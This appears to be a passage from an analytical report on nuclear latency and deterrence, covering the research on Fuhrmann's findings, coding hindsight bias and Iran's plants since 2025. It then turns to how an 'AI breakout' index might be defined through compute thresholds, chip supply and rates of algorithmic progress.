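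Fuhrmann used matching and weighting to find comparable pairs. Matching selects pairs that looked alike before the plant opened, and weighting gives more influence to the pairs that make the two groups similar. These techniques help adjust for differences he could measure, but the method still depends on its central assumption that both groups would have changed by the same amount if no plant had opened.

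When the newly latent state showed restraint, the rivals' foreign policies became 8 to 12 per cent more similar, and the improvement lasted for at least six years. When the state was racing for a bomb, the policies became 10 to 32 per cent less similar.

Fuhrmann reports other benefits for latent states that show restraint. They experienced fewer international crises, and their rivals were less likely to build nuclear weapons. Those allied with the United States eventually hosted more American troops. Latent states without restraint deterred conflict much less reliably, ran a significant risk of preventive attack, and tended to end up in arms races.

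These results fit the theory better than a single average effect would, but voting similarity is only an indirect measure of deterrence. Two rivals can vote together on decolonization or trade and still threaten each other over a border. The results on crises and preventive attacks bear more directly on war. A larger American garrison also may not be a reward for latency. The United States may send troops to reassure an ally that it fears will build a bomb, which would support Fuhrmann's account. Or it may send them because the ally faces a growing threat, which would have little to do with the plants.

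Fuhrmann also examined what leaders in ten countries thought latency could do. According to a secret Brazilian document from 1978, it increased the country's political and economic bargaining power. Spanish officials saw their nuclear capacity as a powerful deterrent against countries in North Africa, according to a 1987 report in the newspaper *El País*. This is good evidence that governments saw latency as a source of influence, but it does not show that the strategy worked. Officials who have spent a great deal on nuclear plants have a reason to believe in their value. Evidence from the other side would be more convincing, such as a North African document showing that leaders decided against a confrontation because of Spain's plants.

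### Whether danger comes before the plants

States do not acquire ENR plants at random. Whitlark and Mehta's own work links latency to long-running rivalries, so latent states might have more disputes than others even if their plants had no effect. Pakistan, for example, began to seek the bomb after losing a war with India in 1971. Its later disputes with India partly reflect the same hostility that led it to build the plants.

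If researchers do not fully control for this danger, latency will look more provocative than it is. The finding that latent targets face fewer disputes could then understate the deterrent effect. The same problem might explain why Mehta and Whitlark did not find deterrence.

But some latent states were unusually safe. Wealth and alliances also help to explain which states build ENR plants, and Belgium, Canada, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands and West Germany were all rich American allies. Starting a fight with any of them meant risking war with the United States, so they would probably have faced few disputes even without the plants. Comparing them with poorer, unprotected states could make latency appear to deter disputes even if it doesn't.

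The usual control for alliances does not solve this, because it records only whether the two states in a pair are allied with each other. For a Soviet threat to West Germany, it would record no alliance, even though the American guarantee mattered. The 2024 study also measured how closely each state's alliances resembled those of the United States, which is a better but still crude measure of whether America would fight for that state.

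Nobody knows which of these biases is larger. They could cancel out by chance, in which case the 40 per cent reduction might be about right.

A similar problem affects the finding that latent states start more disputes, because a leader who plans to challenge his neighbours has a reason to acquire a nuclear option first. The 2024 study offers some support for this. It put the probability that a state pursues latency at 9.9 per cent under a personalist regime and 5.3 per cent under other regimes, and earlier research found that personalist dictators start more conflicts. Some of the aggression that researchers attribute to latency may therefore come from the kind of ruler who wants it.

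The 2024 study used fixed effects to try to account for such differences. This method compares each pair of states only with the same pair in other years, which removes the effect of anything permanent about the pair, such as its geography. Latent targets still faced fewer disputes. The result for latent challengers also held, but was significant only at the 90 per cent level.

This is the best evidence so far that the results do not simply reflect permanent differences between countries. However, a model of this kind uses no information from pairs that never had a dispute, so its results depend on the much smaller number that did. It also cannot control for a danger that changes over time. Pakistan's fear of India grew sharply in 1971, shortly before its nuclear effort did, so comparing Pakistan with itself in earlier years does not separate their effects.

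Fuhrmann's comparison of rivals before and after a plant opens has the same difficulty. Better relations between two rivals may persuade one to keep its nuclear programme peaceful and may also bring their UN votes closer together. Restraint would then be a result of better relations, not their cause. Matching on past votes would help if those votes already reflected the improvement, but not if the government that opened the plant had only just changed its policy.

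### Too few states

These studies have many rows of data but describe few countries. In Fuhrmann's count, which Lodgaard summarizes, only ten states reached full latency without building weapons. States that later built the bomb add some latent years, but many of them were racing to build it at the time.

Every condition in the theory divides this group further. A researcher comparing restrained and racing states needs several of each, with rivals, at a similar time and with similar allies. There may be only a handful of suitable cases, which may partly explain why the estimate for racing states ranges so widely, from 10 to 32 per cent. One unusual country, such as Iraq, could account for much of that range.

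Removing each latent state in turn and estimating the model again is a simple way to find out how much the results depend on any one country. If the effect of racing mostly disappears without Iraq, it is a finding about Iraq. The same test could show how much the results depend on Argentina and Australia, whose small plants produce so many rows in the data.

Better statistical methods can reveal this weakness but can't add more cases, and new cases occur slowly. Fuhrmann's data on rivals also stop in 2010, so they don't cover the strikes on Iran in 2025.

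### Judging restraint after the fact

The restraint condition depends on a coder's judgement of what a government wanted. Fuhrmann asked whether each programme aimed to produce nuclear weapons as quickly as possible or only to keep the option open. The distinction is reasonable and does not depend on whether the state ever succeeded. But a coder working today usually knows whether it did, and that knowledge could bias the judgement.

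For example, a coder who knows that Argentina never built a bomb and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1995 may be inclined to see its programme as restrained all along. A Brazilian official in the early 1980s did not know how the programme would turn out, and Argentina was then secretly building its enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu. If the coder calls the programme restrained because relations with Brazil later improved, the coding itself creates the apparent benefit of restraint.

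Hindsight can produce the opposite mistake when a state was attacked. A coder who thinks of Iraq as a state that raced for the bomb could count Israel's 1981 attack as a penalty for racing, although Iraq's most determined effort came after the attack and may have been partly a response to it.

Testing Fuhrmann's theory also requires evidence about what rivals believed a government was doing, which may differ from what it was doing. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 partly because it thought Iraq had active weapons programmes that no longer existed, so knowing Saddam Hussein's actual plans would not have helped predict the war. A state with a well-hidden weapons programme could receive all the benefits of looking restrained, at least until someone found it.

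Fuhrmann measures outcomes only after a plant opens, which gives some protection against hindsight, but not if later events influenced how restraint was coded. A stronger test would use coders who see only documents written before the year they are judging, including records of what rival governments thought. They could then use their coding to re-estimate the 8 to 12 per cent improvement.

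## Checking a latency dataset against secret plants and Iran's recent history

Hindsight can distort the record of plants as well as the coding of motives. Fuhrmann and Tkach code plants retrospectively, using what researchers now know about when construction and operation began. A study of how quickly a state could have built a bomb needs this retrospective coding, because secret centrifuges also enrich uranium. But a plant can only deter a rival that believes it exists, so a study of deterrence needs contemporaneous coding, which records what outsiders knew about a state in a given year.

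### When rivals learned of the plants

The public file does not include the year outsiders discovered a secret plant, so a user has to find it elsewhere. The table gives that year for one Argentine plant and two Iranian ones. The Argentine construction and operating dates come from *nl_1.2_df*. Accounts of when construction began in Iran differ by about a year.

| Plant | Construction began | Became public | Enrichment began | Years of secret construction | Years of secret operation |
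| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pilcaniyeu, Argentina | 1979 | 1983 | 1987 | 4 | 0 |
| Natanz, Iran | about 2000 | 2002 | 2003 | about 2 | 0 |
| Fordow, Iran | 2006 or 2007 | 2009 | 2011 | 2 or 3 | 0 |

Argentina's government announced Pilcaniyeu itself. An Iranian exile group exposed Natanz, and the leaders of the United States, Britain and France exposed Fordow. None of the three plants was enriching uranium when it was revealed, so a researcher who counts only working plants has no years of secret operation to correct for.

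Argentina has the opposite problem. From 1983 its neighbours knew that it was building an enrichment plant and that it claimed to have mastered the technology, but under the working-plant rule it is coded zero until 1987. Coding by what was known at the time would make Argentina latent in those four years and raise its total from 14 state-years to 18. In a study of pairs of states, with 149 possible challengers a year, that would change about 600 rows.

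Counting from the start of construction includes some years when a plant was secret, but few of them affect a state's score. Argentina was already openly building its Ezeiza II reprocessing plant when work on Pilcaniyeu began, and Natanz was public knowledge before Iran started Fordow. Only the two or so secret years at Natanz could change from latent to not latent.

Small laboratories are a bigger problem. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) says that Iran carried out plutonium separation experiments at a Tehran laboratory in the 1990s, and it refers to an agency report from 2003, the year Iran admitted them. If someone coding the data in retrospect treats the laboratory as a working reprocessing plant from the time of the experiments, Iran gains four to thirteen latent years before 2003, depending on when in the 1990s the experiments began. Someone coding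 at the time would have counted none of those years. The difference is smaller if Iran already qualified as latent because of other plants that outsiders knew about.

A rival may also have known about a plant before it became public. When Fordow became public in 2009, American officials said they had been watching it for several years. Iran's smaller neighbours may have learned of it from the news. A coder using directed dyad-years could enter a different date for each possible challenger, but most of the evidence for those dates is classified.

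### How well American intelligence predicted proliferation

Declassified intelligence estimates are one of the few dated records of what a government believed about other countries' nuclear plans. In *Learning to Predict Proliferation*, Miller (2021) compared close to 200 American assessments of foreign countries' intentions, written between 1957 and 1966, with what the countries later did. Close to 80 per cent of the testable assessments were correct. The assessments were highly inaccurate in the late 1950s but highly accurate in the 1960s, and Miller concludes that the agencies learned from their early failures.

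The *Online Appendix for "Learning to Predict Proliferation"* counts an assessment as correct if it gave an event odds above 50 per cent and the event happened within the stated period, or if it gave odds below 50 per cent and the event did not happen. The default period was ten years. Miller left out 54 statements because they used words such as "might" or "possibly", which no later event could contradict.

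By this measure, 39 per cent of assessments were correct in 1957, 56 per cent in 1958 and 92 per cent in 1960. Most of the early mistakes were false alarms. In 1957 and 1958 analysts predicted 32 times that a country would move toward nuclear weapons, and they were right only 14 times.

The improvement remains when Miller changes the method. With a different list of which states pursued weapons, the share of correct assessments rises from 49 per cent in the 1950s to 83 per cent in the 1960s. Comparing each country only with itself gives a rise of about 43 percentage points, so the improvement does not come from analysts moving on to easier countries. An estimate from 1974 was 89 per cent correct, which suggests that accuracy did not collapse after the Non-Proliferation Treaty gave states a reason to be more secretive.

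Miller also considers other explanations for the improvement. The United States began using Corona spy satellites shortly beforehand, in 1959, but pointed them mainly at countries such as China, India and Israel. The estimates that improved were mostly about Japan and American allies in Europe. President Kennedy made proliferation a higher priority for the agencies, but their estimates had already improved by 1960, before he took office.

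Learning could reasonably explain what is left, though the evidence that analysts did badly at first is weak. All 43 assessments from the 1950s come from two years, and analysts who misjudged the spread of nuclear weapons in general would have been wrong about many countries at once. The full sample has a similar weakness, because five countries (West Germany, Japan, India, China and Sweden) account for 86 of the 199 testable assessments, and an analyst who was right about West Germany in 1961 would probably be right again in 1963.

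The estimates concern intentions, so they cannot show whether Fuhrmann and Tkach dated the plants correctly. They are more useful for coding restraint, because they record what the United States thought a government wanted before anyone knew the outcome.

They also show how easily a latency score could mislead someone trying to predict proliferation. For each of seven countries, the agencies wrongly predicted at least twice in the 1950s that it would seek nuclear weapons, though they judged these countries much better in the 1960s. Apart from Sweden, all of them (Belgium, Canada, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands and West Germany) ran enrichment or reprocessing plants at some point and never built a bomb. A forecaster who relied on a plant count would probably have worried about most of the same countries.

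False alarms may not be typical of other periods. An article in Good Authority, a political science publication, describes research finding that American intelligence underestimated nuclear programmes more often than it overestimated them, with Iraq in 2003 as a major exception. The research also found that assessments were less accurate for larger and more complex programmes, and that IAEA safeguards on civilian technology made assessments more accurate. If these findings hold, coding done at the time will be least reliable for big programmes without inspectors, such as Iran's after June 2025.

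### Whether latency predicts nuclear weapons

Another check is whether a measure predicts which states build nuclear weapons. Ten of the 31 states in the original data, about a third, went on to build them. Fuhrmann's newer levels seem to predict this better, because half of the twenty states that could make enough material for a bomb built one, and none of the thirteen that stopped at laboratory quantities did.

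The newer result is partly circular. A state that has built a bomb must have had enough material for one, so no builder could be in the laboratory group. The count of 31 is also circular, though less so. The United States built its first enrichment plants because it had decided to make a bomb, so the plants were part of the programme rather than an early sign of it.

A fair test would use only the data available at some date to predict what happened afterwards. *The Changing Face of Nuclear Proliferation* (Kaplow 2024) adapts a method of this kind from machine learning, fitting statistical models to a rolling window of years to examine whether the causes of proliferation have changed since 1945. Earlier work mostly assumed they had not. For latency, a researcher could list the states that had working plants but no weapons in 1975 and check which of them had acquired weapons by 2012. Only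 India, Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea acquired usable weapons after 1975, so even a perfect measure could correctly predict at most four acquisitions.

The time between having a plant and having a bomb also varies widely. China produced its first weapons-grade uranium in 1964 and tested a bomb later that year. India tested one about ten years after opening its reprocessing plant at Trombay, and North Korea did so about fifteen years after it first separated plutonium.

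An average of these times would be too short a forecast for a typical latent state, because it leaves out the states that never built a weapon. Japan and the Netherlands have had plants for decades without building a weapon, and Australia, Argentina and Belgium had 51 latent state-years between them without one. Survival analysis, a statistical method for data on waiting times, can include such states by treating each year without a weapon as evidence that the yearly risk is low. Latency is close to a necessary condition for building a bomb, but in most years it does little to predict whether a state is about to build one.

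### Iran's plants since June 2025

Coding Iran for the years after 2012, when the dataset ends, would have been easy until June 2025. Iran had three declared enrichment plants: Fordow, the large Fuel Enrichment Plant at Natanz, and a pilot plant on the same site. According to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), they contained 125 full-sized cascades (groups of connected centrifuges) with more than 20,000 centrifuges. Inspectors last visited the three plants between 27 May and 11 June 2025, when all were working and Fordow and the pilot plant were enriching uranium up to 60 per cent.

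On 12 June, Iran told the IAEA that it intended to set up a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to examine it the next day, but Israel attacked that morning and they never went. The attacks lasted until 24 June, and the United States struck three nuclear sites on 22 June. Using satellite images, the IAEA judged that Fordow had probably suffered very significant damage and that bombs had hit the underground halls at Natanz. The attacks also destroyed the above-ground part of the pilot plant and hit workshops in Tehran, Karaj and Isfahan that made or tested centrifuge parts.

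Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA in July 2025. The two sides met in Cairo in September and agreed on inspection procedures, but Iran ended that agreement in November. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, and satellite images in early March showed damage to the entrance buildings of the large Natanz plant. In September 2026 the agency's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in twenty years, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*.

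As of November 2026, inspectors have access only to the Bushehr nuclear power plant, which they visited in June and September. They have not returned to any of the bombed sites. CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that the IAEA still does not know exactly where the Isfahan plant is or whether it contains nuclear material.

The IAEA's last estimate of Iran's enriched uranium, for 13 June 2025, was 9,875 kilograms, including 441 kilograms enriched up to 60 per cent. The 441 kilograms contain up to 265 kilograms of U-235, enough for about ten bombs at 25 kilograms each, before any losses in further enrichment. The head of the IAEA said in March 2026 that he thought a significant amount of Iran's most highly enriched uranium was in tunnels at Isfahan. But the agency says it cannot give the current size, composition or location of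 Iran's enriched uranium stock.

Iran and its critics disagree about the reason for this gap. Iran told the IAEA in February 2026 that military attacks and continuing threats had made normal inspections impracticable. Britain, France, Germany and the United States replied in a September statement that, according to the IAEA, no technical or nuclear safety reason prevents inspectors from going in (UK government, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran*, 2026). Under either explanation, the missing years are not a random sample. Information about Iran disappeared when its programme mattered most, so dropping those years from an analysis would bias it.

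### Coding Iran for 2024, 2025 and 2026

| What the coder records | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any working plant | 1 | 1 | Unclear |
| Any working pilot or commercial plant | 1 | 1 | Probably 0, but unverified |
| Uranium enriched to 60 per cent (no column in the dataset) | Under inspection | 441 kg on 13 June, then unknown | Unknown |
| Access for inspectors | Regular | Regular until June, then only Bushehr | Only Bushehr |

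In November 2024, the head of the IAEA (2024) said he had just visited the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz, which were under regular inspection.

Iran scores 1 for 2025, as it did for 2024, because the dataset records operation by year and the plants worked for more than five months of 2025. But Iran may have had no working enrichment plant by the end of June. Monthly data would show the change, but few other countries have records good enough to code by month.

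The evidence for 2026 suggests a value of 0 for enrichment. Iranian officials have said the country no longer enriches uranium, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. In September 2025, the Institute for Science and International Security, an American think tank, judged that the Isfahan plant did not appear ready to operate, Iran International reported. But the IAEA says it cannot verify that enrichment has stopped, and it had already said so in February 2026, according to PBS's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*. Fuhrmann and Tkach's five-source test applies to countries that never pursued a plant, and they published no comparable test for deciding that a damaged plant has stopped working.

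Even a 0 for Iran is doubtful because of its laboratories. The June 2025 attacks did not affect the Tehran laboratory where Iran once separated plutonium, or a nearby hot-cell complex used for medical isotopes. The IAEA cannot confirm whether any reprocessing work is going on at either site. Algeria counts as latent in the dataset because of one set of hot cells. A coder who treated Iran the same way could give it a 1 for 2026 even if all its centrifuges had stopped.

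The file also has no code for a damaged plant that is not operating but might be repaired. If Iran repaired Natanz, the coder could enter a second period of operation for the old plant. If Iran moved the surviving centrifuges to Isfahan, the coder would have to add a new row under the rule about moved plants. The same machines could therefore raise Iran's plant total or leave it unchanged, depending on where Iran put them.

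The stock of uranium matters more for breakout time than either choice. Uranium at 60 per cent has lost more than 99 per cent of the U-238 that Iran would have to remove to reach weapons grade. If the stock survived, a small hidden plant could finish the enrichment, so a state that scores 0 could be closer to a bomb than Iran was in 2012, when it scored 1.

The dataset also has no column for expertise. Engineers who survive the bombing of a plant keep their knowledge, which might let Iran rebuild faster than it first built. Nobody can measure that knowledge well from outside. Even Iran's supply of centrifuges was uncertain before the war, because inspectors had been without access to the centrifuge workshops since February 2021.

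A better dataset would let the coder enter "unknown" and give the date of the last inspection. The IAEA's September 2025 report already lists each of Iran's commitments under the 2015 nuclear deal with the date inspectors last checked it, such as 10 June 2025 for Fordow and February 2021 for centrifuge manufacturing. With these dates, users could decide how old evidence can be before they disregard it. But someone who accepts evidence up to a year old would still treat Fordow as working in May 2026, which is almost certainly wrong, so the coder would also need to record the bombing.

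### What the strikes show about deterrence

Iran's latency did not prevent two large attacks within nine months, so latency does not always deter, though hardly anyone claims it does. The statistical studies estimate an average effect over many pairs of states, and adding a few rows in which Israel or the United States attacked Iran would not change that estimate much.

*What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability* (2026) takes the harsher view. It argues that Iran tried to use its ability to build a bomb to serve its strategic goals during the regional war of 2023 to 2025, but that its nuclear programme ultimately made it less secure. The attackers went to great lengths to hit enrichment plants, which supports this argument. It is harder to know what would have happened without the programme, because Israel and Iran had already exchanged direct strikes in 2024 and might have fought again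 over missiles or Iran's allies in the region.

Fuhrmann still defended latent deterrence in August 2026, but admitted that the path for countries that try it "can be rocky and uncertain". On his theory, Iran had the plants and faced high stakes but failed to reassure its enemies. Iran was the only non-nuclear-weapon state in the Non-Proliferation Treaty to have produced highly enriched uranium of this kind. The IAEA's board found it in breach of its safeguards obligations the day before Israel attacked.

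This explanation fits the facts, but it would be more convincing if someone had coded Iran's restraint before the war, because anyone coding it after the attack will be strongly tempted to choose the coding that supports the theory. In March 2025, American intelligence agencies still judged that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon. A coder relying on that judgement might have classed Iran as restrained, and the attack would then count against the theory. If the coder had relied on Iran's 60 per cent enrichment instead, Iran would have been classed as racing and the attack would support the theory.

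The timing of the attacks is also inconclusive. Iran had uranium enriched to 60 per cent from April 2021, but its enemies did not bomb its enrichment plants until more than four years later. Fear of pushing Iran into building a weapon may have held them back, but they may also have been waiting for Iran's air defences and allies to weaken, which would have little to do with latency.

Iran has kept using the threat since the strikes. Mohsen Rezaei, secretary of its Supreme National Security Council, said on 31 October 2026 that Iran was considering whether to keep its ban on nuclear weapons if fighting resumed, but had not decided. i24NEWS reported his remarks in Arabic in *وكالة الطاقة الذرية تدق ناقوس الخطر بشأن منشأة إيرانية لتخصيب اليورانيوم*. Rezaei's warning resembles General Kukoč's in 1977, except that Iran may no longer have a working enrichment plant. The warning's credibility now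 depends largely on the missing uranium, which Iran's enemies can't locate with confidence.

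## Deciding what counts as AI breakout

A nuclear breakout estimate covers the time until a state has enough fissile material for one weapon. An index of AI breakout capacity needs an equally definite endpoint, and recent proposals for international agreements include several candidates.

The most detailed proposal is a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI wants governments to halt progress toward superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task, until someone can build it safely.

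### Candidate events

The easiest event to define is a training run that passes a fixed compute limit. Scher and colleagues would ban new runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². They set a separate limit on post-training, which is further training of an existing model. Anyone with a cluster more powerful than 16 H100s would have to keep it in a declared facility, so that using hidden chips to break the limits would be slow.

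| What the draft treaty limits | Limit (FLOP) | Time to reach it on 16 H100s |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training without approval or monitoring | 10²² | About a week |
| Post-training of a model older than the treaty | 10²³ | About 73 days |
| Any new training run | 10²⁴ | About two years |

The two-year figure comes from MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, which gives it as 730 days. The 73-day figure is a tenth of that. Both figures assume that the chips run at their full rated speed. If the chips ran at 50 per cent of that speed, as Scher and colleagues assume when they estimate costs, the longest run would take four years.

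Most treaty proposals use a training limit of this kind, according to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), though they differ on whether to count post-training and the compute used to run a finished model. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) defines a compute threshold as the amount of compute above which a violation becomes possible, and notes that a treaty can state it as a total (FLOP) or as a speed (FLOP per second). An index needs both, because a breakout ends when the total is reached, and the speed determines how long that takes.

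Governments fear what an AI could do, and the draft treaty defines superintelligence in those terms, as an AI that "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". That definition may work as a statement of purpose, but an index's coders could not use it as an endpoint, because nobody could confirm the event in time to record it. Scher and colleagues say they would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it. Their treaty would therefore presume that anyone who breaks the compute limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence.

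Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, uses a broader definition. He calls a system catastrophically dangerous if it could cause a catastrophe itself, if it could substantially help to build one that would, or if someone could modify it to do either. This covers a model that can automate AI research, which is a more practical endpoint than human extinction. There is still no agreed test for it. A coder would probably have to use a score on a benchmark (a fixed set of test problems), but developers can train models to do well on benchmarks without making them equally good at real work.

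A third possibility is to measure how long a state would need to catch up with the best existing system. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both paused and nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably need a couple of years. These rough guesses are in months and years, the units an index would use.

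Measuring breakout against the best system is difficult because that system keeps improving. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts growth in training compute for the largest models at about fivefold a year. A state could double its chips every year and still fall behind, and the index would show this as a loss of capacity. A working agreement would mostly remove this problem, because the leaders would have stopped advancing. Catching up would then mean reaching a fixed capability that somebody had already demonstrated.

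Some proposals are for a pause. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), for example, proposes a "Compute Pause Button" to stop training runs above a critical amount of compute. A state that has paused still has its chips, engineers and code, so it could restart almost at once. The restart is therefore better treated as the beginning of a breakout, and the end as the first system more capable than any that existed when the pause began.

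That event can be far from the compute limit. MIRI deliberately set its limit below the training compute that developers had already used. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴. By mid-2025 there were between 50 and 100 models above the limit, and the treaty would let people keep using them. A state could therefore break the treaty with a new run of 10²⁴ FLOP and get a less capable model than it already had.

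It might gain more from breaking the post-training limit, which takes a tenth of the compute and starts from a strong model. An existing model is like a stock of partly enriched uranium, because someone has already done most of the work. An index that covered only new training runs would miss this shorter route.

### Are chips the fissile material?

Advanced chips are AI's closest equivalent to fissile material. Like highly enriched uranium, they are physical goods that someone has to make, move and store. They are expensive (16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025), and developers need them in bulk. According to Barnett, training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 of them.

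Barnett notes that a small number of factories produce virtually all high-end AI chips, and that these factories depend on a handful of suppliers for memory and for the lithography machines that print the circuits. New chip-making processes have historically taken decades to mature, so a state cut off from this supply could not soon replace it. Similarly, a state without centrifuges has usually needed ten years or more to get a first enrichment plant working.

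Large numbers of chips are also fairly easy to find, at least for now, because most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres, which need a lot of electricity. Taiwan is in an awkward position because it makes most AI chips but belongs to few treaties, though there is a nuclear precedent for this. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), yet it accepts IAEA inspections under an agreement with the agency and the United States.

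Some analysts think the nuclear comparison is misleading. Jeffrey Kaplow, the political scientist who studied how the causes of proliferation have changed, listed a paper called *There will be no NPT for AI* as in preparation on his 2025 CV. Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI* (2023) argued that governments had accepted nuclear controls because they feared a proven weapon, while there was no hard scientific evidence that AI posed an existential risk. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* stresses that anyone can download and modify many advanced models, and that AI is useful almost everywhere, whereas nuclear power supplies less than 10 per cent of the world's energy.

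The arguments about fear and usefulness are mainly reasons to doubt that governments would sign a treaty or keep to it, but they do not make chips harder to count. Fuhrmann and Tkach could record enrichment plants even though those plants also have civilian uses.

A more damaging objection is that chips, unlike the uranium in a bomb, are not part of the finished product. A state that gives up its uranium gives up the bomb, but a developer can train a model on 10,000 chips for a few months, hand them back and keep the model, which then runs on a single cluster of a few chips. Removing the large cluster after training therefore achieves very little.

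Chips are therefore closer to centrifuges than to uranium, because they set the speed of the work and aren't used up by it. This comparison also suits an index better, since a breakout estimate always needs the speed of the machines. It also explains why Scher and colleagues worry that leaving chips in existence makes breakout time too short. They say that if governments dismantled the chips and the factories, a state might need a decade or more to rebuild the infrastructure. They decided against this to preserve the benefits of existing AI, a compromise similar to the one that left Iran with working centrifuges in 2015.

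The comparison with nuclear latency fails on quantity because the compute needed for a given AI capability falls every year, while the amount of fissile material needed for a bomb does not.

### How fast the compute requirement falls

Developers keep finding better training methods and data, so they can reach the same capability with less compute. Researchers usually call this algorithmic progress, although much of it may come from better data.

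The standard estimate, from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues of language models released between 2012 and 2023, is that the compute needed for a given level of performance fell about threefold each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which Ho also worked on, gives a main estimate of about sixfold a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Scher, estimates between 16-fold and 60-fold. Experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) imply only 2.2-fold.

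*The least understood driver of AI progress*, an article from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, compares most of these figures. Its author's personal best guess is tenfold, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between twofold and 50-fold. The table's last column shows, for each estimate, how long it would take before 10²⁴ FLOP could achieve what 10²⁶ FLOP achieves today.

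| Estimate | What it measures | Annual fall in compute needed | Years for a hundredfold fall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | Small experiments, extrapolated to 10²³ FLOP | 2.2-fold | 5.7 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Initial training of language models, 2012–2023 | 3-fold | 4.2 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Mostly initial training | 6-fold | 2.6 |
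| Epoch AI article, author's guess | All training | 10-fold | 2.0 |
| MIRI, by Scher | Catching up with earlier models, 2023–2025 | 16- to 60-fold | 1.7 to 1.1 |

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Scher measured how quickly the compute needed to reach a capability falls after somebody has first reached it. Ho and colleagues came closer to measuring how much improved methods help developers at the frontier. Catching up is usually easier than advancing the frontier. The follower knows that the goal is possible, may know how the leader did it, and can train on the leader's output, a technique called distillation that can save a great deal of compute. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early small model that kept 97 per cent of a larger model's capabilities with about 3 per cent of the larger model's training compute. Researchers usually leave out the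 compute that went into the larger model, so the follower appears more efficient than the whole process was.

The period and the type of training matter too. Ho and colleagues looked at models only up to 2023 and counted only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data. Scher used models from 2023 to 2025, when post-training had become much more important.

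There is also very little data. For each of a series of benchmark scores, Scher drew a line through the models that had reached it with record low compute. The slopes ranged from a twofold fall in compute a year for a score of 50 to a 30,000-fold fall for a score of 45, which cannot both describe the same underlying process. The 60-fold figure is a weighted average, with weights he chose himself, and the 16-fold figure is the median. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* made a similar direct check, got anything from twofold to 400-fold, and called the method "quite unreliable". In an extreme case that Epoch AI describes, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the training compute. Extended over a year, that would be a 240-million-fold improvement.

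A critic of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* suspected that two wasteful models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, had produced its high figures. Scher removed both and still got 44-fold and 16-fold, and the critic withdrew the point. The critic still thought the result was too high, partly because later models are more likely to have been trained with the benchmarks in mind. But the critic's own forecast for the following year implied a roughly 13-fold fall. Threefold therefore looks too low for catch-up, even to someone who distrusts Scher's method.

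Several other figures remain close to threefold. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three of them, including a guess of about fourfold by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. An index should probably use a high rate for a state trying to reproduce what others have built and a lower one for a leader trying to go beyond it.

Even that may be too simple, because some improvements help more at larger scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found that replacing an older model design with the modern one reduced the compute needed by a factor of 6 at 10¹⁵ FLOP and a factor of 26 at 3 × 10¹⁶. If this pattern continues, a state with few chips gains less from published research than a state with many. However, the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the estimate of 2.2-fold a year applies to runs 100,000 times larger.

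Algorithmic progress does not make compute harder to count, but a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP will not pose the same threat in 2030 as in 2026. The 1974 treaty that limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons did not have this problem, because a 150-kiloton explosion is as powerful now as it was then. MIRI expects its treaty to take one or two years to come into force. If training efficiency improves threefold a year, after two years the 10²⁴ limit would permit models that now need 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If it improves 16-fold a year, the limit would permit models that now need 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

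A capability limit, such as matching a particular model's skill at AI research, would mean much the same in 2030 as now. But whoever codes the index would have to estimate how much compute it takes to reach that limit each year, and published estimates of how that amount is changing differ by a factor of more than 20.

Multiplying every state's score by the same factor each year would be the wrong way to account for gains in efficiency. Every state would steadily approach breakout, and their ranking would not change. Jo and Gartzke's measure of nuclear knowledge had the same fault. If the index instead published unadjusted compute figures, with the assumed rate of progress in a separate column, users could replace the rate when better evidence appears.

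The agreement itself could also change the rate. Scher and colleagues want to restrict research that makes training more efficient, and to allow only approved methods in monitored runs. If these restrictions worked, past trends would be a poor guide to future progress. A state that secretly continued the research would also gain an advantage that could not be detected by counting chips.

### Copied and stolen models

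A state can also skip the training by stealing a model's weights. Barnett puts the weights of the best open models at about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive and takes a little over two hours to send over a one-gigabit connection. The owner may not notice the theft. Smuggling enough uranium for a bomb is much harder, and the owner's accounts should eventually show that some is missing.

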